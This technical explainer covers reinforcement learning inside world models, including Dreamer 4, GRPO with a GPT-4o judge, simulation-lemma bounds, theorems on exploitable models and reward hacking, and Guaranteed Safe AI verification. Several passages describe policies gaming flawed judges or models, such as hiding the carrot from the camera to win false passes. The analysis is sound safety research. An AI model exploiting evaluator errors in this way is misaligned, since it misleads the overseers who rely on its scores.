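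Because the update ignores the size of the advantage, tasks with large rewards can't dominate tasks with small ones. The drawback is that a very bad outcome counts no more than a slightly disappointing one. Suppose action A gains 2 points half the time and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Action B gains 1 point 90% of the time and loses 9 otherwise, for an average of 0. If the policy picks each action half the time, the value of the state is 0.25. Action B beats that value on 90% of tries and action A on only 50%, so the update favours B even though its average is lower. This does little harm in Minecraft tasks where the reward is 0 or 1. But with a driving score in which a rare crash is supposed to outweigh many small gains, it could cancel much of the penalty the designers chose.

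The last part of the update is the *behavioural prior*, a frozen copy of the policy head as it was after imitation. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for the distance between the current policy and this copy. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a choice between actions is

KL = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the frozen copy and the sum runs over the actions. With two actions, raising one from 40% under the prior to 50% costs 0.02. Raising it from 1% to 50% costs 1.61, about 80 times as much. The policy can therefore shift freely among things that players often did, but it needs a strong reason to do something they almost never did. The penalty has a weight of 0.3, against 0.5 for each of the two averages.

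Hafner and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. It probably also limits model exploitation, since the world model was trained on the same recordings and is most reliable where players often went. This protection is incomplete because the penalty applies to one action at a time. At 20 actions a second, a series of individually ordinary actions can still lead somewhere no player has been. The penalty also doesn't correct evaluation errors that affect ordinary behaviour. For example, if the reward head often scored picking up cobblestone as picking up iron ore, a policy could keep collecting cobblestone with little penalty.

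### Comparing attempts in a group

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an algorithm developed for language models, needs no value function. In *World-Gymnast*, the policy starts from one image of a scene and one instruction, such as "put carrot on plate", and makes eight attempts of up to 40 steps each inside a video world model. GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, then scores each attempt from every third frame, giving 1 if the robot completed the instruction and 0 if it didn't. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every action in that attempt.

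If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46 (dividing by seven rather than eight, as World-Gymnast does). A pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.46 = +1.62 and a failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.46 = −0.54. The policy update makes all the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and all the actions in the other six less likely. This assigns credit crudely, since a robot that knocks the plate, recovers and then places the carrot gets +1.62 for knocking the plate too. With enough groups, the useless actions should average out because they also occur in failures.

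An error by the judge has a larger effect than one wrong label in eight might suggest:

| Judge's verdicts in a group of eight | True pass | False pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 true passes | +1.62 | none | −0.54 |
| 2 true passes and 1 false pass | +1.21 | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| 1 false pass only | none | +2.47 | −0.35 |

In the middle row, the advantage of the attempt that wrongly passed rises from −0.54 to +1.21, the real successes lose a quarter of their advantage, and the remaining failures get a more negative one. The error in the bottom row is more serious. If all eight attempts fail and the judge scores them correctly, every score is the same and World-Gymnast discards the group. If the judge wrongly passes one of them, the algorithm keeps the group and gives the false pass the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

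Hard tasks produce many groups in which all eight attempts fail. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of failures will pass at least one attempt in about a third of these groups. If the policy really succeeds on 1% of attempts, about five out of six passes will be false. Whether this ruins the training depends on which failures the judge passes. If its mistakes are random, they add noise, but successful attempts are still the most likely to pass, so the policy should still improve, only more slowly. But if the judge always passes attempts in which the gripper hides the carrot from the camera, the policy can learn to hide the carrot. World-Gymnast takes a majority vote of five judgements when it measures a policy's success rate inside the model. This would cut false passes to about 0.1% if the 5% errors were independent, but voting won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

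The world model can also cause a false pass, if the generated video shows the carrot landing on the plate when a real carrot would have slipped. The judge is then right about the video, and the error is in the world model's dynamics. Judge errors and dynamics errors are hard to tell apart from the scores alone. World-Gymnast's prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artifacts from the video model. This is sensible, since harmless visual glitches shouldn't count as failures, but it might also make the judge more likely to accept an impossible grasp.

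The method also needs a policy that already succeeds sometimes. At a success rate of 2%, about 85% of groups contain no success. World-Gymnast had this problem when it trained a comparison policy in a hand-built simulator, where the starting policy often moved in the right direction but rarely finished the task. For that policy, it replaced the pass/fail score with partial credit of 0.1 for each of several signs of progress, such as grasping or lifting the object. This brings back the risks of rewarding progress instead of results.

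Composite scores such as NAVSIM's suit a group method because they rate a whole plan rather than each step. However, normalising within the group discards the size of the differences between plans. If four of eight plans crash and score 0 while the other four score 1, the advantages are −0.94 and +0.94. If four plans score 0.83 and the other four score 0.84, the advantages are the same. A scene in which the plans differ only slightly in progress therefore affects the policy as strongly as one in which half of them crash. Normalisation preserves the order of the plans within each scene, but the designers' weights no longer determine how much one scene matters compared with another.

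World-Gymnast has no behavioural prior. It drops the usual divergence penalty to make training more stable and encourage exploration. The algorithm still clips each update. It stops reinforcing an action from a successful attempt once that action is 28% more likely than when the policy made the attempt, and stops discouraging an action from a failed attempt once it is 20% less likely. This limits how far the policy moves in one round, but over many rounds the policy can move any distance from where it started. World-Gymnast acknowledges that policies might exploit false physics generated by the video model.

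### The length of a rollout

A long rollout can show whether the robot finished the job, but its later steps build on the model's earlier errors. World-Gymnast's video model takes only the last 20 frames as input, so in the second half of a 40-step rollout it works entirely from frames it generated. Dreamer 4's model uses the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. If the player looks away from a chest for longer than that, the model has no record of what was in it.

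In Dreamer 3, Hafner and colleagues use rollouts of only 15 steps, each starting from a state in recorded experience, and a value function called the critic estimates the return beyond those steps. By the *Dual-Frontier* bound, going from 40 steps to 15 would cut the worst-case harm from misprediction about sevenfold. But most of the return then depends on the critic. With a discount factor of 0.997 and the same reward at every step, the first 15 steps account for only 4.4% of the total value. The critic learned its estimates largely from other short rollouts in the same model, so it can pass on the model's mistakes about the distant future even though no single rollout goes that far. To counter this, Dreamer 3 also trains the critic on real recorded sequences, with a smaller weight. The policy learns only from imagined sequences.

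Full rollouts suit tasks where success is visible only at the end and comes within a few dozen steps, such as putting a carrot on a plate, because they avoid the errors of a value function. If a task lasts thousands of steps, no current video model could reliably simulate the whole rollout, so some kind of value estimate is hard to avoid.

### Planning at the moment of action

A machine can also use its world model to choose actions directly. It searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted score, carries out the first action, observes what happened and searches again. Murphy calls this decision-time planning, and uses background planning for training a policy in advance on the model's rollouts. Decision-time planning can tailor each choice to the exact situation, while a trained policy has to generalise from its training. But planning takes time at every step, and the number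 of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. In Dreamer 4, each action combines one of 121 mouse movements with 23 keys that are each pressed or not, which gives about a billion possible actions at a single step. Planners therefore search only a sample of sequences, and they usually add a value estimate at the end for the same reason that Dreamer does.

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero (2020), which played Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched with the exact rules of the game. MuZero instead learned a model that predicts only what the search needs, namely the reward, the value of a position and which moves are promising, without reconstructing the board or the screen. It also trained a policy and a value network on the results of its searches and used them to guide later searches. MuZero therefore did not fully separate planning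 from policy training. Neither does World-Gymnast, which runs extra reinforcement learning from a single image of the scene the robot is about to face.

Some planners fix the whole sequence of actions before seeing any of the results, which can make them too cautious. In Murphy's example, one first move always leads to a payoff of 20. The other leads at random to one of two states, each requiring a different second move to earn 30, and the wrong move earns nothing. A fixed sequence that starts with the second option earns 15 on average, so the planner takes the 20. A policy that chooses its second move after observing the state earns 30 every time. Policies trained in rollouts don't have this problem, because they choose each action after the model has generated the state.

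Planning doesn't remove either source of error, since a planner also picks whatever scores highest in the model. Each new search starts from the real situation, so prediction errors don't build up from one real step to the next. But if the warehouse robot's model wrongly predicts 2% damage on the fast route, every new search will pick that route again.

### Updating the model with new data

Dreamer 4 never acts in the game while it learns, so if its policy finds an error in the world model, nothing in training will correct the error. Dreamer 3 keeps playing as it trains, and adds the new experience to the recordings that its world model, critic and policy learn from. If the policy starts to exploit a mistake in the model, it will try the same behaviour in the real game, the result will be recorded, and the model can learn that the behaviour doesn't work. This correction isn't available when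 real attempts are too dangerous or expensive.

World-Gymnast saved its policies' attempts on real robots, around 100 for each of four tasks, and used them to train the video model further before another round of reinforcement learning. Murphy describes a more cautious version in which each update mixes the new data with data from earlier policies. Without the older data, the model might become accurate about what the latest policy does but forget the situations that earlier policies met. The next round of training could then lead the policy back into those situations.

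New recordings correct the evaluation only if they come with new scores. In Dreamer 3 they do, because the game provides the true reward for each step and the reward predictor learns from it. World-Gymnast's real attempts improve the video model, but GPT-4o still judges the generated videos the same way. If it wrongly passes attempts in which the gripper hides the carrot, more accurate video won't correct that error.

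## What can be proved about simulated and real value

Before a team relies on a simulated score, it needs to know how far the score can be from the policy's real value. A correct ranking of the policies may be enough instead, because a learner can then find the best one even if every score is wrong. Theorems limit the gap between simulated and real value, but the limits are weak for long tasks. Theorems about ranking show that a model that doesn't reproduce the real ranking exactly will usually put some pair of policies in the wrong order.

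### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the simulation lemma, from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Kearns and Singh were designing a program that builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores, and they needed a rule for when it had tried a state often enough for its estimates to be usable. Suppose the environment has a finite number of states, and the model gets every reward and transition probability right to within α. If α is small enough, every policy's value in the model is within ε of its real value, where ε is the gap the designer is willing to accept. The guarantee has to cover every policy at once because training keeps changing the policy.

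The required α is on the order of (ε/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that count towards value, and G is the largest total reward a policy could collect in T steps. The number of trials per state grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, so halving the accepted gap ε takes 16 times as many trials.

The requirement is strict because errors multiply along a rollout. The probability of a sequence of states is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if the model makes each step of a 100-step sequence 1% too likely, it makes the whole sequence 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely as it should be.

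Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a simpler modern version. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap for any policy is at most

ε_R/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a trip really ends in damage 20% of the time and the model predicts 10%, that share is 0.1 for the trip.

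As in the *Dual-Frontier* bound, the reward term grows in proportion to the effective horizon, and the dynamics term grows roughly with its square because a wrong state can affect all the reward that follows. The table shows how much difference errors of 0.01 can make.

| γ | Largest possible value | Reward error | Dynamics error, standard bound | Dynamics error, tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
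| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the bottom row, the standard bound is ten times the largest possible value, so it rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr traced this to a flaw in the usual proof, which lets the model misplace another 1% of the total probability at every step. After more than 100 steps, it has misplaced more probability than there is. They instead tracked the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−δ)ᵗ, which for δ = 0.01 is still 37% after 100 steps. This gives the bound in the last column:

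1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−δ))

Lobel and Parr also proved that no smaller bound can hold in general. In their example, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the model has a small chance at each step of moving to a state that gives no more reward. If that chance is 1% and γ = 0.99, the model predicts a value of about 50, but the real value is 100. A small error at each step can therefore halve the predicted value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how engineers train the simulator rather than from a tighter bound, for example by training it against policies that expose its errors.

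The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but training picks whichever policy scores best in the model. If the gap between simulated and real value is at most B for every policy, the trained policy's real value is at most 2B below the best possible. In the worst case, the model undervalues the best policy by B and overvalues the trained one by B. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the gap at each step into two parts and arrives at the same factor of two. "Response error" is a wrong result for the states that the policy reaches in the real environment, and "state-displacement error" comes from applying the simulator's results to the wrong mix of states.

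By the same reasoning, if two policies' simulated values differ by more than 2B, the one with the higher simulated value also has the higher real value.

### Measuring error by distance

The lemma treats every wrong prediction as equally wrong. If a robot stops at 2.000 metres and the model predicts 2.001 metres with certainty, the model has put all of its probability on the wrong state, so δ is 1 and the guarantee is useless. Timor and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far the predicted state is from the real one. For environments without chance, they prove that the gap is at most

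ε_rew/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)ε_dyn / [(1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))]

provided that γL_f(1+L_π) is less than 1. The symbols have these meanings:

- **ε_rew** is the largest error in the learned reward for any state and action.
- **ε_dyn** is the largest distance between the predicted next state and the real one.
- **L_f** limits how far apart two next states can be, per unit of difference between the states and actions that led to them.
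- **L_r** is the same limit for the real reward.
- **L_π** limits how much the policy's action changes per unit of difference in the state.

The last three are Lipschitz constants, a standard measure of how sensitive a function's output is to its input.

The proof bounds the error at each step of a rollout. After one step, the predicted state is off by at most ε_dyn. At the next step, this error grows by a factor of up to L_f(1+L_π), because a wrong state affects the next state both directly and through the policy's action. The model also adds a new error of up to ε_dyn. An error in the state changes the reward by at most L_r(1+L_π) times its size. The condition ensures that discounting shrinks the weight of future steps faster than the error grows.

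Suppose γ = 0.9, L_f = L_r = 1, L_π = 0, and the evaluation and dynamics errors are both 0.01. Evaluation error then adds at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 to the gap between simulated and real value. Dynamics error adds at most 0.9 × 0.01/(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.9, a bound nine times as large.

However, L_π = 0 means the policy takes the same action in every state. If L_π rises to 0.1, the bound on the value error caused by dynamics error rises from 0.9 to 9.9. Above about 0.11, the condition fails and there is no bound. This is a serious restriction because a useful policy has to adapt its actions to the state.

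The restriction is partly an artefact of the formula, which treats every reaction as if it increased the error. Suppose a robot drifts off a line and its policy steers it halfway back at each step. Any error in its position then halves each time. The formula accounts for how strongly the action depends on the position but ignores the direction of the correction, so it multiplies the error by 1.5 instead of 0.5, and the condition fails even though the policy is correcting the error.

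Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 small test problems, 150 artificial and 375 from a standard family of control problems. The real gap never exceeded the bound. At the median, the bound was about 65 times larger than the real gap (29 times for the control problems and 286 times for the artificial ones). But in each group, the gap came within about 0.1% of the bound on at least one problem, so a smaller bound would need further assumptions. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails.

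They also used the bound to work out how to divide a budget between recording transitions and labelling rewards. The best split depends on how fast each error falls with more data. In one artificial environment, ten times as much data cut the reward model's squared error about ninefold but cut the dynamics model's by only about a fifth. This is plausible, since a reward is one number and a next state consists of many. But the reward in that environment was a fixed function that the researchers could query exactly. People's judgements are harder to collect and may not follow any fixed function, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluation error is usually easier to reduce.

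Both this bound and the simulation lemma depend on the largest error over all states and actions, which no test can measure, because a test covers only the situations included in it. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes an extreme example, a world model written as code with one rule of the environment missing. Its predictions were correct to within a billionth at every test point, yet it captured almost none of the available return. More test points of the same kind would not have revealed the error, because none of them involved the missing rule. Some training methods lower the predicted reward wherever the model seems uncertain, but code with a missing rule gives no sign of uncertainty.

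### Random and systematic evaluation errors

The bounds assume that every evaluation error pushes the score in the worst direction. Many errors are closer to random, as when a tired rater is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh. Timor and colleagues show that random errors do much less harm. Their proof concerns REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that changes the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. If the errors average zero and are independent of one another and of what the policy does, the average update is the same as with correct rewards. Individual updates vary more, but the extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts.

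Using more rollouts doesn't average out a systematic error, or bias, so REINFORCE maximises the real reward plus the total bias. The bias does harm only if the policy can change that total. If the judge of the carrot task added 0.1 to every attempt, the policy would learn the same behaviour as before. Adding points only to attempts with a hidden carrot would change what it learns.

The distinction affects how a team should spend its labelling budget. Paying two raters to score each rollout halves the variance of the noise in each score, but the budget then covers half as many rollouts, so the noise adds as much variance to the update as before. Using one rater on twice as many rollouts is better here because it also averages out more of the randomness in the policy's actions.

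The proof relies on updates being proportional to the reward, so it doesn't automatically apply to Dreamer 4, which uses only the sign of each advantage, or to GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. With those methods, even errors that average to zero might change what the policy learns.

### Whether the model ranks policies correctly

A large gap between simulated and real value doesn't change the ranking of policies if the gap is the same for every policy. If a driving model makes every trip look 10 points worse than it is, the best policy still has the highest score. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* separates the error that policies share from the error specific to each policy, and only the specific part can change the order. In its experiments, 45 trained policies ran in learned models of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure.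 The models put about 98% and 90% of the pairs of policies in the right order, respectively, but 45 finished policies are a tiny sample of the policies that training could reach.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers whole sets of policies instead. It calls two transition models *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In practice, one is the learned world model and the other is the real environment, so exploitability concerns dynamics error. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) had already given the same kind of definition for evaluation error, calling two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment.

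The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. If two models rank the policies in such a set differently, they must put at least one pair in opposite orders, unless one of the models is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

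In general, two rankings can differ without reversing any pair of policies. A crude model might give equal values to some policies whose real values differ, yet never rank a worse policy above a better one. Such a model would lose detail but would be safe to optimise. The theorem shows that no such model exists on these sets.

Suppose the warehouse robot also has a medium route, and its model predicts slightly too little damage on the fast one.

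| Route | Speed | Real damage | Real value | Predicted damage | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 20% | 0 | 16% | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 10% | 0.3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 0% | 0.6 | 0% | 0.6 |

The model ranks the three routes correctly, but it can misrank a policy that chooses among them at random. Taking the fast route on 55% of trips and the slow one on 45% is really worth 0.27, a little less than always taking the medium route. In the model, this mixture is worth 0.38, more than the medium route's 0.3.

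### Why some pair must be reversed

The proof uses small changes to a policy. At any policy, the real value and the simulated value each have a gradient, which is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises that value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change are then a reversed pair.

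In the warehouse, for example, the robot could move 3% of its trips from the fast route and 2% from the slow route to the medium route. This would raise its real value by 0.003 and lower its simulated value by the same amount.

The harder part of the proof deals with gradients that point the same way throughout the open set. With a finite number of states and actions, a policy's value solves a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions are parallel throughout a small region, they are parallel everywhere.

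Any two policies with the same real value are connected by a continuous path of policies along which the real value stays constant. Because the gradients are aligned, the simulated value also stays constant along this path, so the two policies have the same simulated value. The simulated value also rises whenever the real value does, so the two rankings are identical. If a model's ranking differs from the real one, the gradients must therefore be misaligned somewhere, which produces a reversal.

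The theorem also covers reversals among good policies that a learner might keep, because the set of all policies within some small distance of the best value contains an open set. So does the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a neural network with far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states, because such a network can't change each probability separately. This is a gap in the proof, and there is no particular reason to think such networks are safer.

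### Rewards, and small sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for rewards four years earlier. Their proof is simpler because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times how often the policy earns it. Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* needed the gradient argument. That argument also gives a new proof of the result for rewards.

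Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen, but it never scores a worse result above a better one, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

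This second reward fails too if the robot can skip rooms at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and has a real value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten earns a lower reward, 0.9 on average, but has a higher real value, 1.9.

The difference is that without randomness there are only eight policies. For any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward can differ from the true one without reversing any pair. They gradually change the true reward into its opposite, so every pair of policies must eventually swap order, and the two tie just before they do. Stopping at the first tie gives a reward that ties two policies without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small correction. The proof fails if the policies' visits to states and actions differ along only one dimension, because then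 every pair ties at once.

No matching guarantee exists for world models. The counterexample has two states and three policies, which earn the reward in both states, in only one, and in neither. Every transition model ranks these policies in the same order, so no model can rank them differently without reversing a pair. This disproves a general guarantee, but only with a case in which no model can do harm. It is therefore weak evidence that small sets of policies are dangerous, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which tasks and sets would allow a guarantee.

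The same work shows that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would reverse it in the real environment too. Comparing the two policies' scores therefore can't show which kind of error caused the reversal. However, a wrong reward can sometimes cause a reversal that no wrong model could. Suppose a robot earns points only for its actions, regardless of its state, and none of the policies being compared reacts to the state. Errors in the predicted states then can't change the ranking, but rewarding the wrong action still can.

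### The safe horizon

The warehouse reversal changed the values by only 0.003 in each direction, which no operator would notice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines a weaker property. Two models are ε-exploitable if they reverse some pair and each of them separates the two policies by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

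H = [ (1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

Here δ means the same as in the simulation lemma. The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's tight bound, because a reversal of more than ε requires at least one of the two policies to have a gap of more than ε.

Suppose the designers accept reversals of up to ε = 1, the most a policy can earn in a single step. With a model error of δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, it is (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101 steps. Reducing the model error by a factor of 100 therefore makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long.

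The required accuracy rises this steeply partly because ε is fixed. A loss of 1 is 9% of the maximum return when the effective horizon is 11, but only 1% when it is 101. If the designers accept a loss of 9% in both cases, an error of δ = 0.001 is small enough for 101 steps, so a horizon nine times as long requires a model with one tenth the error. For long tasks, setting the tolerance as a share of the maximum return is probably more useful than setting it as a fixed amount.

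Even so, current systems are far from meeting the guarantee's conditions. Dreamer 4's effective horizon is about 333 steps. With ε = 1, δ would have to be below about 0.000009, so the model would have to misplace less than one part in 110,000 of the probability for every state and action. A video model's δ is likely to be close to 1, because a prediction with a few slightly wrong pixels counts as the wrong state. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to Dreamer 4, but that doesn't show that the model contains large reversals.

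Small examples in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* show that δ is only weakly related to the damage. They have three states, an effective horizon of 10 and policies that vary in a single probability. One wrong model with δ = 0.81 reversed pairs of policies by at most 0.66, while a more accurate one with δ = 0.64 reversed them by up to 4.35. The formula allowed for 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. A third model, made by mixing the true probabilities with equal chances for every state, had δ = 0.14 and reversed no pairs. The effect of an error depends on which policies it helps, which δ does not measure.

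### Whether a learner finds the reversals

The theorems establish that a reversed pair exists, but training may never go near it. In the three-route warehouse, the model is exploitable by the formal definition, but training in it still leads to the best policy, which is to always take the slow route. A learner that follows the simulated gradient shifts trips from the fast and medium routes to the slow one, and every such step also raises the real value.

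Skalse and colleagues similarly call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour that is valuable in reality but scores badly, even though a learner would hardly ever find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so its reward can ignore the climate without harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different definition of reward hacking, partly because a useful definition should distinguish a reasonable but imperfect reward from one unrelated to the objective.

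A learner optimises for high scores, so it tends to find the policies that the model overvalues. Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards have produced reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and should test a policy before deploying it.

Dreamer 4's penalty for moving away from imitated play is one such limit. It can't remove every reversal, because even a small neighbourhood of policies contains an open set. But it does control how much value a reversal can lose, because value changes continuously with the policy, so policies that are close enough together differ little in value.

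### Models that are right only about value

A world model doesn't have to predict everything correctly. The warehouse model could get the colour of every box wrong without changing any route's score. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions that assign a number to each state, if both models give the same result for one step of the value calculation. That step adds the expected reward to the discounted number for the next state. As the two sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model does.

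Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed the requirement so that a model only has to give each policy its correct value. Many imperfect models can do this, because they can leave out any detail that doesn't affect any policy's value. If a model gives every deterministic policy its correct value, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in reality. But if the model gives even one of them the wrong value, the guarantee can fail, because that policy may be the best one and its value in the model may be too low.

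Correct values can also hide errors that cancel out. If the warehouse model predicts 10% damage on the fast route instead of 20%, and the evaluation function gives damage a weight of 10 instead of 5, the simulated value is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, which is correct. If the team then corrects only the weight, the simulated value rises to 0.5. A model that gives correct values under one evaluation function may need retraining when the designers change the function.

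In practice, a learner can fit values only for policies it has some experience of. The best-known case is MuZero, a game-playing system that predicts only the quantities its search uses. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies it didn't encounter in training, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero's policy network reduces the problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

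## Proposals to verify a policy against a world model

The bounds on model error apply to every policy at once, which is one reason they are so loose. A proof about one finished policy in one written-down model can give a much tighter bound. In December 2022 David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as "davidad", proposed a plan for safe AI centred on such a proof. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* would let a powerful AI system act only after a program had proved that the system's policy keeps the probability of specified harms below a limit. The proof would apply to a world model that people can read and understand.

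*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) widened the plan into a family of methods that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to build tools for these methods, with Dalrymple as its first director.

### From world model to deployment

The plan has five steps:

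1. People and AI systems write an explicit world model, and experts review each change to it, much as programmers review each other's code.
2. Stakeholders state which outcomes they want and which they can't accept, and AI systems help to translate their answers into the terms of the model.
3. A reinforcement learner searches for a policy that does well in the model.
4. A checker tries to prove that the policy keeps the specified harms below the limit. If it fails, the search continues.
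5. Stakeholders review the result, and the policy runs for a limited time.

The first three steps are training in a world model, with the added requirement that people understand the model. Current learned models are far from meeting that requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide, and a trained black-box simulator, such as Dreamer 4's, is at level 1. Level 3 requires a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

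The specification is a hard constraint instead of a penalty in a reward. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example that amounts to

P(the AI's control harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

where both cases use the same chance events. The formula has gaps. An accident with a thousand victims counts the same as an accident with one, and someone whom the AI could have rescued but didn't does not count at all.

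The fourth step can also feed back into the third. When the checker finds situations where the policy breaks the limit, the learner can add them to its training data.

### What a model checker does

A model checker is a program that accounts for every possible course of events in a model instead of sampling some of them. Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross a lane where forklifts drive, and its chance of being damaged must not exceed 1% per delivery. On each attempt in the model, the robot gets across (79.1%), a forklift damages it (0.9%), or it backs out unharmed (20%). The policy is to try again after backing out.

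Let p be the probability that the delivery ends in damage. After backing out, the robot is where it started, so

p = 0.009 + 0.2p

which gives p = 0.009/0.8, or 1.125%. The policy fails. A tester who measured only single attempts would have found 0.9% and passed it. If the robot instead takes a slow, safe route after backing out once, the probability of damage is 0.9% and the policy passes.

A larger model has one such equation for each state, and the checker solves them together. This gets harder as the number of states grows. Ten robots that can each be in 100 places have 100¹⁰ possible arrangements, or a hundred billion billion. Continuous quantities such as speed make this worse, because engineers first have to divide them into a finite number of ranges. Turan, Collins and colleagues, who published a roadmap for a prototype in May 2023, reported promising early experiments with learning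 these divisions, but only with few quantities.

For systems too large to solve in full, researchers look for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. One kind gives every state a number that is never negative. For the robot that tries once and then takes the slow route, this would work:

| State | Number | Average number after the next step |
|---|---|---|
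| About to cross | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| On the slow route | 0 | 0 |
| Delivered | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged | 1 | 1 |

The number never rises on average, and the number for damage is 1, so the probability of damage from the start is at most 0.01. Checking this takes one small calculation per state. A powerful, untrusted AI system can therefore search for the certificate, as long as a small, trusted program checks it.

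### Combining what stakeholders want

Dalrymple's 2022 plan keeps predictions separate from preferences, so people who disagree about goals can still share one world model. AI systems called elicitors help each person express their wishes in the model's terms. Some elicitors look for a course of events that the person would probably hate even though it satisfies everything they have asked for. ReQueST searches for high-reward examples for the same purpose.

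Turan and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which people score decisions directly. A person tells a program which features of a decision they care about, and the program proposes a measure for each, such as the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) for fairness. The features start with equal weights. The person adjusts the weights with sliders and immediately sees how the ranking of sample decisions changes.

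To combine several people's scores, they suggest Nash bargaining. This method picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains over a fallback. In their version, the fallback is a lottery in which one randomly chosen stakeholder decides alone. Suppose a manager and the warehouse staff score three speed limits for the robots:

| Speed limit | Manager's score | Staff's score | Result against the fallback (0.5 each) |
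|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 0 | Staff lose |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.7 | Both gain 0.2, product 0.04 |
| Low | 0 | 1 | Manager loses |

Nash bargaining picks the medium limit. If the manager scored out of 100 instead of 1, adding up the scores would favour the high limit, with 100 against 70.7 for the medium limit, but Nash bargaining would still pick the medium limit. This is an advantage because different people's scores have no common unit. However, the method doesn't determine who counts as a stakeholder, and listing the day shift and the night shift separately would give the staff more influence.

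ARIA has funded six teams to study how specifications can reflect the values of society, according to a page on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme still treats this as an open problem, especially when people's preferences are only partly known.

### What a proof establishes

A proof about the forklift crossing shows that, *if* the model's probabilities are right, the policy damages the robot on at most 1% of deliveries. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, since a policy can do well in sampled rollouts and still fail in rare situations within the same model. Showing by sampling, with 95% confidence, that a harm has a probability below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 rollouts in which the harm never occurs. Even then, the result holds only for the mix of starting situations in the sample. The proofs that Dalrymple wants would cover every starting situation in an infinite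 family.

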